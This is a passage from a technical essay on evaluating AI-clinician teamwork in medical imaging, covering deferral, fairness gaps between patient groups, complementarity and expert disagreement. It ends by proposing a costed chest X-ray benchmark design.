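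Collecting clinicians' answers also takes a lot of their time. In Collab-CXR, about 21,000 readings at an average of 167 seconds each add up to nearly 1,000 hours of radiologists' time, for only 324 films. Google avoided collecting new readings for CoDoC by using decisions already on record. A hospital's archive can supply such decisions, but not what a different reader would have decided, or what the same reader would have decided after seeing the AI's output.

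Madras and colleagues suggest collecting decisions from many people, on the grounds that people's decisions follow common patterns. This would make data easier to gather. But a system that learns only from pooled answers can't tell which reader is best for a case, so it can't make good use of each reader's limited time.

Datasets often have either clinicians' answers or patients' demographic data, but not both. Collab-CXR has answers from many radiologists but apparently doesn't record patients' race. For FairHAI, Zhang and colleagues chose four datasets that record patient groups, but simulated the clinicians. They criticize Madras and colleagues' method for needing to know a patient's group when the decision is made, although only one of its two versions does.

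Finally, most of the measures require one correct answer per case. Deferral rules use it to compare the AI's errors with the human's, and equalized odds uses it to divide patients into sick and healthy. Researchers therefore often merge several people's answers into one, even when they have each person's answer. The galaxy dataset came with 30 people's answers for each image, but Pesenti and colleagues used only the majority vote and left out the images on which people disagreed most.

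### One hospital, 1,000 patients

Suppose a hospital has 800 patients in group A and 200 in group B. The AI is right on 92% of group A and 80% of group B, and clinicians are right on 88% of both. In the last two rows, the hospital picks the 100 deferred patients at random from one group:

| | Right in group A | Right in group B | Right overall | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 736 (92%) | 160 (80%) | 89.6% | 12 points |
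| Clinicians alone | 704 (88%) | 176 (88%) | 88.0% | 0 points |
| Defer all of group B | 736 (92%) | 176 (88%) | 91.2% | 4 points |
| Defer 100 from group B | 736 (92%) | 80 + 88 = 168 (84%) | 90.4% | 8 points |
| Defer 100 from group A | 644 + 88 = 732 (91.5%) | 160 (80%) | 89.2% | 11.5 points |

Deferring all group B cases to clinicians achieves complementarity and cuts the gap from 12 points to 4. If clinicians have time for only 100 cases, the team still beats both the AI and the clinicians, but the gap is 8 points. Neither a deferral benchmark with no limit on reading time nor a fairness benchmark that tested only the AI would show this result.

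Coverage and the separate accuracies of the AI and the clinicians aren't enough to work out the result either. The last two rows both have 90% coverage, but only one achieves complementarity. To calculate the gap, the hospital has to know which patients the clinicians read.

Now suppose that the reference standard is the majority vote of three experts on a yes-or-no question, and that they split two to one on 40 cases in group B. All 40 of the AI's errors in group B are on these cases, as are 16 of the clinicians' 24. If the hospital instead scores each answer by its chance of matching a randomly chosen panel member, an answer on a split case earns two-thirds of a point for siding with the majority and one-third for siding with the dissenter:

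| Group B | AI: matches majority | AI: expected matches with one member | Clinicians: match majority | Clinicians: expected matches with one member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 unanimous cases | 160 | 160 | 152 | 152 |
| 40 split cases | 0 | 40 × ⅓ = 13.3 | 24 | 24 × ⅔ + 16 × ⅓ = 21.3 |
| All 200 cases | 160 (80%) | 173.3 (86.7%) | 176 (88%) | 173.3 (86.7%) |

The clinicians' eight-point lead disappears, so deferring all of group B gains nothing. Yet neither the patients nor anyone's answers have changed.

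Which score is closer to the truth depends on how often the majority is right. Suppose that follow-up proves the majority right on a share q of the split cases, and that this share is the same whatever the AI or the clinician answered. If the panel's unanimous answers are all right, the number of right answers in group B is

AI: 160 + 40(1 − q) = 200 − 40q

Clinicians: 152 + 24q + 16(1 − q) = 168 + 8q

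These are equal when q is two-thirds. Deferring group B prevents about 11 errors if the majority is right on 36 of the 40 split cases, but adds eight if it is right on only 20. The hospital could find out how often the majority is right by following up those 40 patients, but only if it had kept the individual votes needed to identify them.

Deferring only the split cases would be better still, if the system could identify them. Group B would then have 160 + 24 = 184 right answers by the majority standard, or 92%. This would close the gap with group A with only 40 reads. Group B's accuracy against a random panel member would still rise from 86.7% to 90.7%. In practice, it may be hard to predict which cases will split a panel, as Borgohain and Mariathas found with physicians' judgments of written advice.

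A single score can also stay the same while patients' results change. In the screening study Allegretto reported, cancer detection and recalls rose together, so the share of recalled women who had cancer stayed about the same. That share alone would not show that more women had their cancer detected or that more healthy women had false alarms.

### When accuracy and fairness improve together

In the example, sending clinicians the group that the AI serves badly improves both accuracy and fairness. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, worked out when a team can achieve complementarity and what this implies for fairness. They divide cases into types, within which the AI's error rate a and the unaided clinician's error rate h stay the same. They assume that the team's error rate on each type depends only on a and h and lies between them. It is therefore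 a weighted average:

team's error rate = (1 − w) · a + w · h

Here w is the weight on the clinician's answer, which may vary between types of case. If ā and h̄ are the average error rates, the team's improvement on the AI alone is

covariance of w and (a − h) − (h̄ − ā) · average w

The covariance is large when the team relies on clinicians mainly where the AI is weakest compared with them. The other term is the accuracy lost by relying on clinicians who are less accurate on average. When the hospital defers 100 patients from group B, w is 0 in group A and 0.5 in group B. The covariance is 0.0096 and the loss is 0.016 × 0.1 = 0.0016, leaving an improvement of 0.008, which matches the rise in accuracy from 89.6% to 90.4%.

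If w is the same for every type of case, the covariance is zero, so the team can't beat its better member. Complementarity is also impossible if one partner is at least as accurate as the other on every type. Each partner must therefore be more accurate than the other on some types of case, which can create a fairness problem if those types correspond to patient groups.

Donahue and colleagues prove that a team with complementarity can't improve on unaided clinicians for every type of case. They take this to mean that at least one group must do worse than with clinicians alone, which is slightly too strong. When the hospital defers all group B cases to clinicians, group A gains and group B stays at the clinicians' 88%, so neither group is worse off. With only 100 reads, group B falls to 84%, which is worse than with clinicians alone.

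The result applies to types of case, so every patient group can still benefit. When the hospital defers only the 40 split cases, both groups reach 92%, compared with 88% for clinicians alone. The split cases are the type that doesn't improve, because clinicians still decide all of them.

Complementarity can also make the accuracy gap between groups larger than it is for the AI alone. Suppose group A makes up 80% of cases, the AI is right on 85% of both groups, and clinicians are right on 95% of group A and 80% of group B. If the AI defers all group A cases to clinicians and decides the rest, the team is right on 93% of cases overall, compared with 85% for the AI alone and 92% for clinicians alone. However, the team is ten points less accurate on group B than on group A.

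Donahue and colleagues give a condition under which the team's gap in accuracy between its best and worst types of case can't exceed the larger of the AI's and the clinicians' own gaps. The AI must be more accurate than clinicians on one of those two types and less accurate on the other. If the same partner is more accurate on both, there is no such guarantee. For example, the AI might be right on 90% of one type and 80% of the other, and clinicians on 70% of both. If clinicians always follow the AI on the first type and never on the second, the team scores 90% and 70%. Its gap is then 20 points, compared with 10 for the AI and zero for clinicians.

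The experiment by Groh and colleagues resembles this case. Their AI was more accurate than the generalists on both light and dark skin. With its help, the gap in the generalists' accuracy between light and dark skin became larger than both their own unaided gap and the AI's gap.

The theory is limited too, because it excludes teams whose members reach a better answer by conferring than either would have given alone. It also assumes that the clinician's error rate on each type of case is fixed, but participants in the galaxy experiment became more or less accurate depending on the mix of images in their list.

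### Why confidence alone is not enough

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that confidence alone can't guarantee a good result, even when both partners are perfectly calibrated. A hospital that asks the AI and the radiologist how confident they are, instead of collecting paired answers, therefore has no guarantee that combining their judgments will work well.

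The theorem by Peng and colleagues covers yes-or-no questions where both kinds of error count equally. Each partner gives a calibrated probability, which means that among the films given an 80% chance of pneumonia, 80% show it. A fixed rule with no randomness turns these probabilities into a yes or a no without using the film. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it is at least as accurate as the less accurate partner for any set of patients. They prove that a reliable rule must always follow the same partner, apart from ties at exactly 50% and cases where a partner is completely certain.

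These two invented hospitals, with 100 films each, show why:

| AI's probability | Radiologist's probability | Films | With pneumonia, hospital 1 | With pneumonia, hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| 80% | 40% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 40% | 80% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 40% | 40% | 40 | 20 | 10 |

In each hospital, the AI and the radiologist are both calibrated and each is right on 70 films, so testing them separately would show no difference between the hospitals. But following the more confident partner, or averaging the two probabilities, gives 60 right answers in hospital 1 and 80 in hospital 2. A rule that answers "no pneumonia" whenever the two disagree gives 80 in hospital 1 and 60 in hospital 2. To choose the right rule, a hospital needs records of both answers and the true diagnosis for the same films.

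A partner that is completely certain is an exception, because a calibrated probability of 0% or 100% is never wrong. Peng and colleagues suggest letting one partner override the other only in such obvious cases, as with automated line calls in tennis. Software that clears normal chest X-rays doesn't meet this standard, because it missed some abnormal ones in the British silent trial.

The theorem isn't an argument against learning to defer. Peng and colleagues note that combining predictions can work when the partners' errors are independent, or when a system has learned from data how their answers relate to the truth. Deferral methods can learn this relationship if they train on paired answers. FairHAI makes the errors independent artificially, by simulating the clinician. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often a simple confidence rule would fail in real hospitals.

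Even paired data may go out of date. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model people who double-count evidence that the AI shares with them, as Agarwal and colleagues found radiologists doing. The benefit of advice is then

value of the AI's extra information − loss from using the advice badly

Suppose a clinician makes 12 errors per 100 cases alone and 10 with AI advice, while an ideal reader with the same information would make 7. The AI's information could prevent 5 errors, but 3 of them remain because the clinician uses it poorly.

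In this model, the best arrangement depends on how much information the person and the AI share. When they share little, even a weak AI's advice helps. When they share a moderate amount, advice from a weak AI makes people's decisions worse, while advice from a stronger one improves them. When they share most of it, assisted decisions are never best. If people don't learn to use advice better, an AI that keeps improving eventually does best alone. These results are theoretical, but they give a reason to repeat tests of assisted reading when a hospital changes its AI.

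### The case for testing one thing at a time

A narrower test can isolate a cause, as the galaxy experiment did with the mix of images. Pesenti and colleagues chose galaxies because people can classify them without special training, which also made the experiment cheap. Payments of £1.20 to each of the 300 people recruited and £5 to each of the 15 best performers come to £435. The experiment produced 33,900 usable answers, more than the radiologists in Collab-CXR gave in nearly 1,000 hours.

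Testing only deferral can also be useful. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) compared a deferral method with a version that also used the model's uncertainty. For pleural effusion, both had an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines the share of cases found with the share of alarms that are correct), but the version with uncertainty deferred 36% of patients instead of 69%. This is good evidence that uncertainty helps to choose which patients to defer, though the comparison doesn't show whether all patient groups benefit equally.

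Some tests would be impractical with clinicians. MEDFAIR trained models more than 7,000 times, and FiFAR includes 300 scenarios. A hospital could not ask its radiologists to read a new set of images for each training run or scenario. A test that changes the AI, the routing, the clinicians and the labels at once can also be hard to interpret, because any of them might have caused a bad result.

These are good reasons to keep single-purpose tests for developing and comparing methods, but weaker reasons to rely on them when deciding how to treat patients, because the 1,000-patient example shows that a limit on reading time can double the gap between groups even if the AI and the clinicians stay the same. A hospital that measures everything on the same cases can still report accuracy, gaps, workload and disagreement separately, and then change one part of the arrangement at a time to find the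 cause of a problem.

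## How a joint benchmark could be built

To measure fairness, deferral, complementarity and expert disagreement on the same cases, researchers would need a dataset that nobody has yet collected. The design below is a proposal for one using chest X-rays. Some parts come from published studies, which are named where they are used. The rest, including the numbers of patients and readers, is a suggestion.

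### What to record for each patient

The test set would contain X-rays from 4,000 patients, 2,000 in each of the two groups researchers want to compare. They would record each patient's image, clinical history, age, sex and, where hospitals collect it, race. They would also need a diagnosis for each patient that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the X-ray.

A CT scan can often supply the reference standard for a chest X-ray. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (Damar and Yaman, 2026) scored a commercial AI and an emergency physician against the CT report on eight findings, in 920 emergency patients who had a chest X-ray and then a CT scan within four hours. But doctors order CT scans for patients they are worried about, and three-quarters of the 920 had at least one of the findings. The AI was also in routine use at the hospital,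 so its output may have influenced who got a scan. Finally, CT shows some things that no one could see on an X-ray, so some misses are unavoidable.

A joint benchmark could reduce the selection problem by adding a random sample of patients who had no scan and following their records for several months. It should report results separately for scanned and unscanned patients, because follow-up can miss disease that a scan would have found.

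Twelve radiologists would read the films in four teams of three. Each team would cover 1,000 patients, and all three members would read every patient's films. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, call this a mixed split-plot design and recommend it for reducing the number of reads per person. It also suits deferral because, if every batch comes from one team's patients, the system can send any film to any member of that team, as in a small department. Researchers then wouldn't have to pool readers as Sun and colleagues did.

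Radiologists would do these reads unassisted, with the films in random order. Each radiologist would have a code so that a system could learn individual strengths. The software would log the time spent on each film and its place in the session, so researchers could look for changes in performance during a session. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) did this with data from six earlier reader studies.

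### Assisted reads and hidden repeats

Each radiologist would also read a random quarter of the films with the AI's output. The two reads would be at least a month apart, which *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* describes as common practice to keep readers from remembering a case. Radiologists would read half of these films first with the AI's output and the other half first without it.

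*Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (Olayinka, 2026) shows why the dataset has to keep reads made with AI suggestions separate from reads made without them. Five readers had marked cell nuclei in breast-cancer images under both conditions, and Olayinka compared their answers with those of a different AI. The readers agreed with that AI 54.7% of the time on average in both conditions, but in 19.6% of the 5,188 pairs of answers, the reader's two answers differed. A benchmark that used one kind of read in place of the other would therefore get the average right but about one in five individual answers wrong, and deferral depends on individual answers.

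The AI suggestions did not cause all of those changes. The readers had always worked without the suggestions first, so practice may have played a part, and people change their minds when they see a case again anyway. To measure ordinary inconsistency, each radiologist would reread 50 films without AI and without being told the films were repeats. For *LUCQUE* (2026), a lung-screening dataset from Quebec, one radiologist produced similar data on a small scale by marking 51 scans again after at least four months.

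### Why three sets of reads must stay apart

Researchers need radiologists' answers for training a system, setting the reference standard where no scan or follow-up exists, and scoring. Each answer should be used for only one of these purposes.

Suppose three radiologists are each right on 80% of films, their errors are independent, and the reference is their majority vote. Each will match the reference 84% of the time. A fourth radiologist who is just as good will match it only 74% of the time, because she had no vote. *G4 & the balanced metric family* describes the usual safeguard in medical device trials, a reference panel of independent experts separate from the readers.

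Using the same films for training and scoring would distort the result even more. A system that memorized which of the three readers was right on each film would score 99%, but it would score 80% on new films if the readers all had the same strengths. A system trained on the panel's opinions could also learn the panel's habits and get credit for repeating them.

Each team would read another 400 films for training. A separate panel of five experts would read a random quarter of the test films and set the reference for any that lacked an outcome. The experts' individual votes would show how much the results depend on disagreement among them.

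### Batches, capacities and stored answers

In each round, the system would receive a batch of 100 films and the number of minutes each of the three radiologists has available. For each film, it would choose the AI, a specific radiologist or, on films with assisted reads, a specific radiologist who sees the AI's output. The benchmark's server would return the chosen radiologist's stored answer, and the system would then give its final answer. The system could optimize its choices across the whole batch, as the best methods in FiFAR do, or ask a second radiologist after seeing the first one's answer, as long as both had time. Any film that a radiologist had no time left to read would wait for the next batch.

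In some rounds, a radiologist would be absent or shifts would be uneven. Developers of deferral methods often leave out such conditions. For instance, *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) explicitly excludes missing annotations, changes in expert behaviour and limits on availability from the setting it analyses.

The system would also choose the order of each radiologist's list, because order determines how long patients wait. *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI* compared a first-come, first-served list with one where software moved suspected aortic tears to the top. Suppose a radiologist has ten films, five from each patient group, and spends three minutes on each. If all the group A films come first, group A waits nine minutes on average and group B waits 24. Each extra film also delays those behind it, so the penalty for deferring can't be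 constant. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) makes the same point about human review of language models' answers, where the penalty for deferring depends on the current state of the system when reviewers' capacity is limited.

### What stored answers can't show

Researchers can test any new AI against stored unassisted reads, which is called replay, because the radiologists made those reads without seeing an AI's output. Assisted reads can't be replayed with a new AI because each was made with a particular AI on the screen. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, six radiologists read every chest X-ray four times, in two sessions a month apart, to test two versions of one kind of software, one tuned to catch more disease and the other to raise fewer false alarms. In the proposed benchmark, every new AI would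 need 3,000 fresh assisted reads. It would make sense to open the unassisted part to anyone and collect assisted reads only for a few systems that have done well there.

Replay also assumes that a radiologist would give the same answer on any list and at any hour. The galaxy experiment gives one reason to doubt this. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* cites another, a workshop in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. Their specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning, or 110 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. The large studies of routine screening found no similar difference, so it is unclear how large the problem is in practice.

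A small prospective arm could measure how reading from a deferral system's list affects accuracy. Each of the 12 radiologists would reread 200 test films, 100 in such a list and 100 in an ordinary mix. If a fifth of answers change on rereading, as in Olayinka's data, the arm would estimate the effect to within about 3.6 points. That is enough to detect a ten-point drop like the one among the galaxy participants, but not a two-point drop.

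### Deferral as a treatment with an effect

With stored reads, researchers know what both the AI and the radiologists would have answered on every film, but a hospital that uses deferral usually lacks this information. In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) show what the hospital can still find out without it.

They treat deferral like a drug whose effect one wants to measure. Each case has two potential outcomes: whether the human would be right and whether the AI would be right. The effect of deferring a case is the difference between them. If the hospital can run the AI on every case, including those it deferred, it can calculate the average effect directly:

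effect on deferred cases = human's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them

gain for the whole system = (deferred cases / all cases) × effect on deferred cases

In the opening section's example, deferring 20 films out of 100 corrected five answers and introduced one error. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the deferred films (4/20), but by only four points over all the films. Both numbers are useful, because the first measures how much the radiologist improves accuracy on the films she reads, and the second measures the gain for patients as a whole.

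Palomba and colleagues applied this to seven deferral methods and five datasets, including about 4,400 chest X-rays with real readers' answers. With the best method and a target coverage of 80%, deferral raised accuracy on the deferred X-rays by about 21 points. The effect was about 26 points for men, but smaller for women and not statistically significant at any coverage. They conclude that deferral benefits male but not female patients.

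That conclusion is too strong. They tested on a fifth of the data, so only about 175 films, split between men and women, were deferred at that coverage. They also required a P value below 0.000075 because they ran hundreds of tests. A real benefit for women could easily miss that threshold, and they don't report a direct comparison of the two effects.

#### When the hospital sees only one answer

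Sometimes only the AI's or only the clinician's answer to a case is available, and the other can't be recovered. When a hospital lets the AI decide some films without a radiologist, it doesn't know what a radiologist would have said about them. An outside auditor may lack the AI's answers on deferred cases if the software's owner won't release them.

Here Palomba and colleagues use regression discontinuity, a method that economists often apply to rules with a cut-off. If a system defers films whose score reaches a threshold, those just above and just below it should be much alike, except in who decided them. One fits a line to the accuracy on each side, extends both lines to the threshold and measures the jump:

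effect at the threshold = human's accuracy just above it − AI's accuracy just below it

If accuracy near the deferral threshold approaches 80% on the AI's side and 88% on the radiologist's, deferring a borderline film raises the chance of a correct answer by eight percentage points. The hospital should then defer more films if its radiologists have time. If the two accuracies are nearly equal, the threshold is about right, provided that a reading costs nothing.

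The result applies only to borderline films. The method also needs many of them, and on real data Palomba and colleagues found few significant jumps, partly because their test sets were small. The method fails if something else changes at the threshold. Researchers can check whether patients' ages also jump there, whether scores bunch up on one side, or whether similar jumps appear at thresholds nobody used. No check can rule out a change in the readers themselves. Palomba and colleagues cite an experiment in which telling people that the AI had deferred a case changed their accuracy.

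The framework also covers only one human and assumes that deferring one case does not affect another. That assumption does not hold when reading time is limited. If a whole batch is assigned at once, there may be no fixed threshold. Stored reads are therefore the better tool for a department with several busy readers, and regression discontinuity is more useful for auditing a simple system already in operation.

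### The scores

Let T be the share of patients for whom the team's final answer is right at a given capacity, A the share for the AI alone and C the share for unassisted radiologists. A subscript g marks the same quantity within a patient group. The benchmark would report, at several fixed capacities:

- team result = T
- gain = T − max(A, C)
- gain in group g = T_g − max(A_g, C_g)
- worst-group result = the lowest T_g
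- deferral rate in group g = deferred patients in g / all patients in g
- delay in group g = average time from the film's arrival to the final answer

The earlier example of 1,000 patients shows how these scores can point in different directions. The AI was right on 92% of group A and 80% of group B, and clinicians were right on 88% of both:

| | Defer 100 from group A | Defer 100 from group B | Defer all 200 in group B |
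|---|---|---|---|
| Team result | 89.2% | 90.4% | 91.2% |
| Gain | −0.4 points | +0.8 points | +1.6 points |
| Gain in group A | −0.5 points | 0 | 0 |
| Gain in group B | −8 points | −4 points | 0 |
| Worst-group result | 80% | 84% | 88% |
| Deferral rate, group A | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Deferral rate, group B | 0% | 50% | 100% |

The four-point loss in group B is measured against clinicians who read all of that group's films, which the limit of 100 reads doesn't allow. The benchmark should therefore also include a simple baseline that stays within the limit, such as sending clinicians the films on which the AI is least confident until the 100 reads are used up.

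Subtracting the better of A and C from T tends to understate the gain slightly, because chance affects both estimates and the larger one is likely to be too high. It is safer to report T − A and T − C separately, each with its margin of error, and to claim complementarity only if both are clearly above zero. For rare findings, sensitivity and false alarms should replace accuracy throughout.

### The same scores under soft labels

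On the films that the panel of five has read, the benchmark would calculate every score again with soft labels. The simplest version gives an answer credit equal to the share of the panel that agrees with it. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, propose a more elaborate one for ranking AI systems. They estimate how often each rater makes each kind of error, work out the probability of each possible truth from the raters' answers, and give credit in proportion:

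credit = Σ (probability of truth c) × (value of the answer if c is true)

Suppose 20% of films show pneumonia. Two panel members, who each catch 80% of pneumonias and correctly clear 90% of healthy films, say a film shows pneumonia. A third, who is right on 95% of both kinds of film, says it doesn't. The probability that a film shows pneumonia and receives these three readings is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.0064. The probability that it is healthy and receives them is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.0076. Given the readings, the probability of pneumonia is therefore 0.0064 / 0.0140, or 46%. An answer of "pneumonia" would earn full credit under a majority vote, 67% under vote shares and 46% under this method.

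The method assumes that raters' errors are independent once the truth is known. If most of the panel makes the same systematic error, the model will overestimate those raters' accuracy, so the benchmark should report the plain vote shares beside the model's estimates.

Bonagiri and colleagues also suggest a useful test of any ranking, which is to leave out some raters at random and see whether the order of the systems changes. They argue that a majority vote can never be perfectly stable if even one item was decided by a single vote. Their proof sketch also has to assume that the systems' scores are close enough for one changed label to reorder them, which will often be true when leading systems differ by a point or less.

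### Whether to combine the scores

A single composite score would give developers a clear target and prevent them from advertising only the measure on which their system leads. It would also suit hospitals, which have to weigh everything together because they can choose only one arrangement.

But any composite contains a judgement about what matters, and a small change in that judgement can reverse the ranking. Damar and Yaman's results show how easily this happens. They combined the AI and the physician in two ways, reporting a finding if either had seen it or only if both had:

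| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician alone | 62.0% | 92.5% | 87.4% |
| AI alone | 73.0% | 97.0% | 93.0% |
| Either saw it | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Both saw it | 45.0% | 99.5% | 90.4% |

Both combinations are less accurate than the AI alone. But the AI alone missed 333 findings and raised 181 false alarms, while the "either" rule missed about 123 and raised about 613. The "either" rule is therefore better if a miss counts for more than about two false alarms. Few doctors would hesitate to give a missed pneumothorax more weight than that, but they might be less sure about a faint opacity.

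A composite of accuracy and fairness can also let a gain for most patients offset a loss to a few, as equity-scaled AUC does. A better benchmark would rank systems by their errors, weighted by seriousness, and publish the weights. It would include only systems that leave no patient group worse off than under the hospital's current arrangement. It should also report the separate scores so that hospitals with different priorities can apply their own weights.

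### How many patients

The number of patients depends mostly on how precisely one wants to know the gap between groups. For two groups with accuracies p and q and sizes m and n, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √( p(1 − p)/m + q(1 − q)/n )

When the hospital in the example defers 100 group B patients, the team is right on 92% of 800 patients in group A and 84% of 200 in group B. The gap is eight points, with a margin of error of 5.4 points, so the true gap could be from under three points to over 13. Almost 90% of the uncertainty (measured as variance) comes from the smaller group. With the same 1,000 patients split evenly between the groups, the margin would shrink to 4.0 points. A margin of two points would require about 2,000 patients per group. Results for the whole population would then have to weight the groups by their true shares.

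Measuring sensitivity takes far more patients. *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service* gives an example: measuring a sensitivity of 81% to within ten points takes 59 patients with the disease, or 236 patients in total if a quarter have it. Measuring a difference in sensitivity between patient groups is even harder. If 10% of the 4,000 patients have a finding and sensitivity is 80% in both groups, the margin for the difference is nearly eight points. Damar and Yaman didn't compare patient groups because several of their findings had only 65 to 101 positive cases.

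Researchers can add extra patients with the disease to the benchmark. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* used 500 cases, half of them cancers. But the proportion of cases with the disease can change how people read them, so a moderate increase in that proportion is safer than an even split.

### Why the number of readers matters too

The margins of error so far allow only for chance in which patients enter the test. The choice of radiologists is also partly chance, and 12,000 reads by 12 people are not 12,000 independent observations. *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, a commentary, criticizes a study for treating over 16,000 data points as independent when they came from 11 radiologists who had read many of the same 50 cases. This probably overstated the statistical significance of the study's results.

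The standard remedy is multi-reader multi-case analysis. Researchers have several readers interpret the same cases under two arrangements, such as with and without AI, and then separate the variation due to readers from the variation due to cases. In the model that Hillis and Schartz use, the variance of the difference between the two arrangements, averaged over r readers, is

(2/r) × [ V + E − Cov₁ + (r − 1)(Cov₂ − Cov₃) ]

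V measures how much the effect of the arrangement differs from reader to reader. E is the chance error in one reader's result, which comes from the particular cases sampled and the reader's own inconsistency. The covariances measure how much errors vary together because everyone read the same cases: Cov₁ for one reader under both arrangements, Cov₂ for two readers under the same arrangement, and Cov₃ for two readers under different ones. Adding patients shrinks every term except V, and only adding readers can reduce the uncertainty that comes from V.

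Hillis and Schartz work through an example based on five radiologists who looked for tears of the aorta on two kinds of MRI. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in AUC, a new study would need 170 patients with six readers or 213 with five. With three readers, even 2,000 patients would not be enough. Conclusions about only the five radiologists in the study would require 126 patients. For any claim about readers in general, Hillis and Schartz advise using at least four readers, and preferably more.

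A simplified case shows the same effect. Suppose the benefit of AI advice varies across radiologists with a standard deviation of three points, and each radiologist reads an unlimited number of films. The estimated average benefit would still have a margin of error of 7.5 points either way with three radiologists, and 1.9 points with 12.

The proposed benchmark would have 12 radiologists to study pairing the AI with one person, but only four teams to study sharing work within a department. In the simplified case, treating the four teams as the units would widen the margin from 1.9 points to 2.8, so the benchmark's conclusions about departments would be weaker.

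The benchmark should also publish the individual reads, under suitable controls. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of lung nodule studies, could not calculate proper margins because none of its included studies reported paired data for each reader and case.

### What it would cost

Three reads of each test film come to 12,000 reads, or 600 hours at an assumed three minutes each. The other parts more than double this:

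| | Reads | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 test films, three readers each | 12,000 | 600 |
| 1,600 training films, three readers each | 4,800 | 240 |
| Assisted reads of 1,000 test films | 3,000 | 150 |
| Hidden repeats, 50 per radiologist | 600 | 30 |
| Panel of five on 1,000 test films | 5,000 | 250 |
| Prospective arm, 200 films per radiologist | 2,400 | 120 |
| Total | 27,800 | 1,390 |

Each of the 12 radiologists would work for about 95 hours. The reads would cost $278,000 at $10 each, the value that Agarwal and colleagues put on a radiologist's time. Hospitals would also have to extract the images, link them to scans and follow-up, and pay for the server. This is a lot of money for one dataset, but it would require only about a third more reads than the existing Collab-CXR dataset.

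Three minutes is close to the average of 167 seconds in Collab-CXR. Other images would take more or less time. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* cites averages of 35 and 76 seconds for mammograms in British screening. At those speeds, 12,000 reads would take between 117 and 253 hours. The same paper gives 2.81 minutes for tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography.

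Sampling could reduce the number of reads. Suppose the AI has low confidence on 30% of the films. Radiologists could read all of those and a random fifth of the rest, and each film in that fifth would count five times in the scoring. This would cut the 12,000 reads to 5,280. The random fifth is needed to measure how radiologists do on films where the AI has high confidence. However, a later AI may have low confidence on different films, for which the benchmark would have few reads and wide margins of error.

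### Privacy, intersecting groups and tuning to the test

The dataset would hold sensitive information about patients and about radiologists, whose error rates might interest employers or lawyers. Soen and colleagues warn that patterns of deferral could also leak demographic information, for example if a system sends nearly all the patients from one group to a human. Researchers already share such data under conditions. According to Yu and colleagues, the 324 films behind Collab-CXR are available under a research agreement with Stanford, and the radiologists' answers are available on request. A joint benchmark could keep its test data on a server and release only group totals, leaving out very small groups.

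Patients also belong to several groups at once. Two sexes, three age bands and four racial groups make 24 combinations, and 2,000 patients in each would mean 144,000 reads. With only 4,000 patients, each combination would have about 167. If the system's true accuracy were 90% in every combination, the lowest of the 24 measured accuracies would still average about 85.5% by chance. The benchmark should therefore name in advance a few combinations where earlier studies suggest a problem, and compare the worst result with what chance alone would produce. Some small groups would still go unmeasured until larger datasets are available.

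Developers may also adjust their systems to any public test until the score goes up. If 20 unrelated systems each had a true accuracy of 90%, the best would score nearly 91% on the 4,000 patients by chance. In replay, the server returns the chosen radiologist's answer, so a developer could collect all the answers by submitting the same system many times with different assignments. Submissions should therefore run on the server without sending anything out, and each developer should get only a few. The organizers could also hold back one of the four teams until the end of the year and then release its training reads, so that the final test would cover new patients and new radiologists together.

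### A cheaper start

Researchers could begin without collecting new reads by writing the scoring software and testing it on Collab-CXR, which has reads from real radiologists, and on FiFAR, which has capacity limits. This would show whether the rules work and the scores are sensible, but neither dataset is enough to determine which method is best for patients.

The next step would be a pilot in which four radiologists each read 200 films and 20 hidden repeats, which takes about 44 hours in total. Its main purpose would be to estimate how much readers differ, since every sample-size calculation depends on that. *QICOM* (2026), which presents software for comparing image quality, also requires a pilot before anyone calculates the size of a confirmatory study. Its protocol for a first study has eight readers, 24 cases and four hidden repeats.

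A first usable version could then have 1,000 patients, 500 from each group, and two teams of three radiologists. It would take 3,000 reads, or 150 hours, plus the training reads. It would measure a gap between groups to within about four points, which is enough to detect one as large as the example AI's 12 points. The organizers could add the remaining patients and teams if the leading systems were too close to separate, and run the prospective arm only for the two or three systems that a hospital might use.
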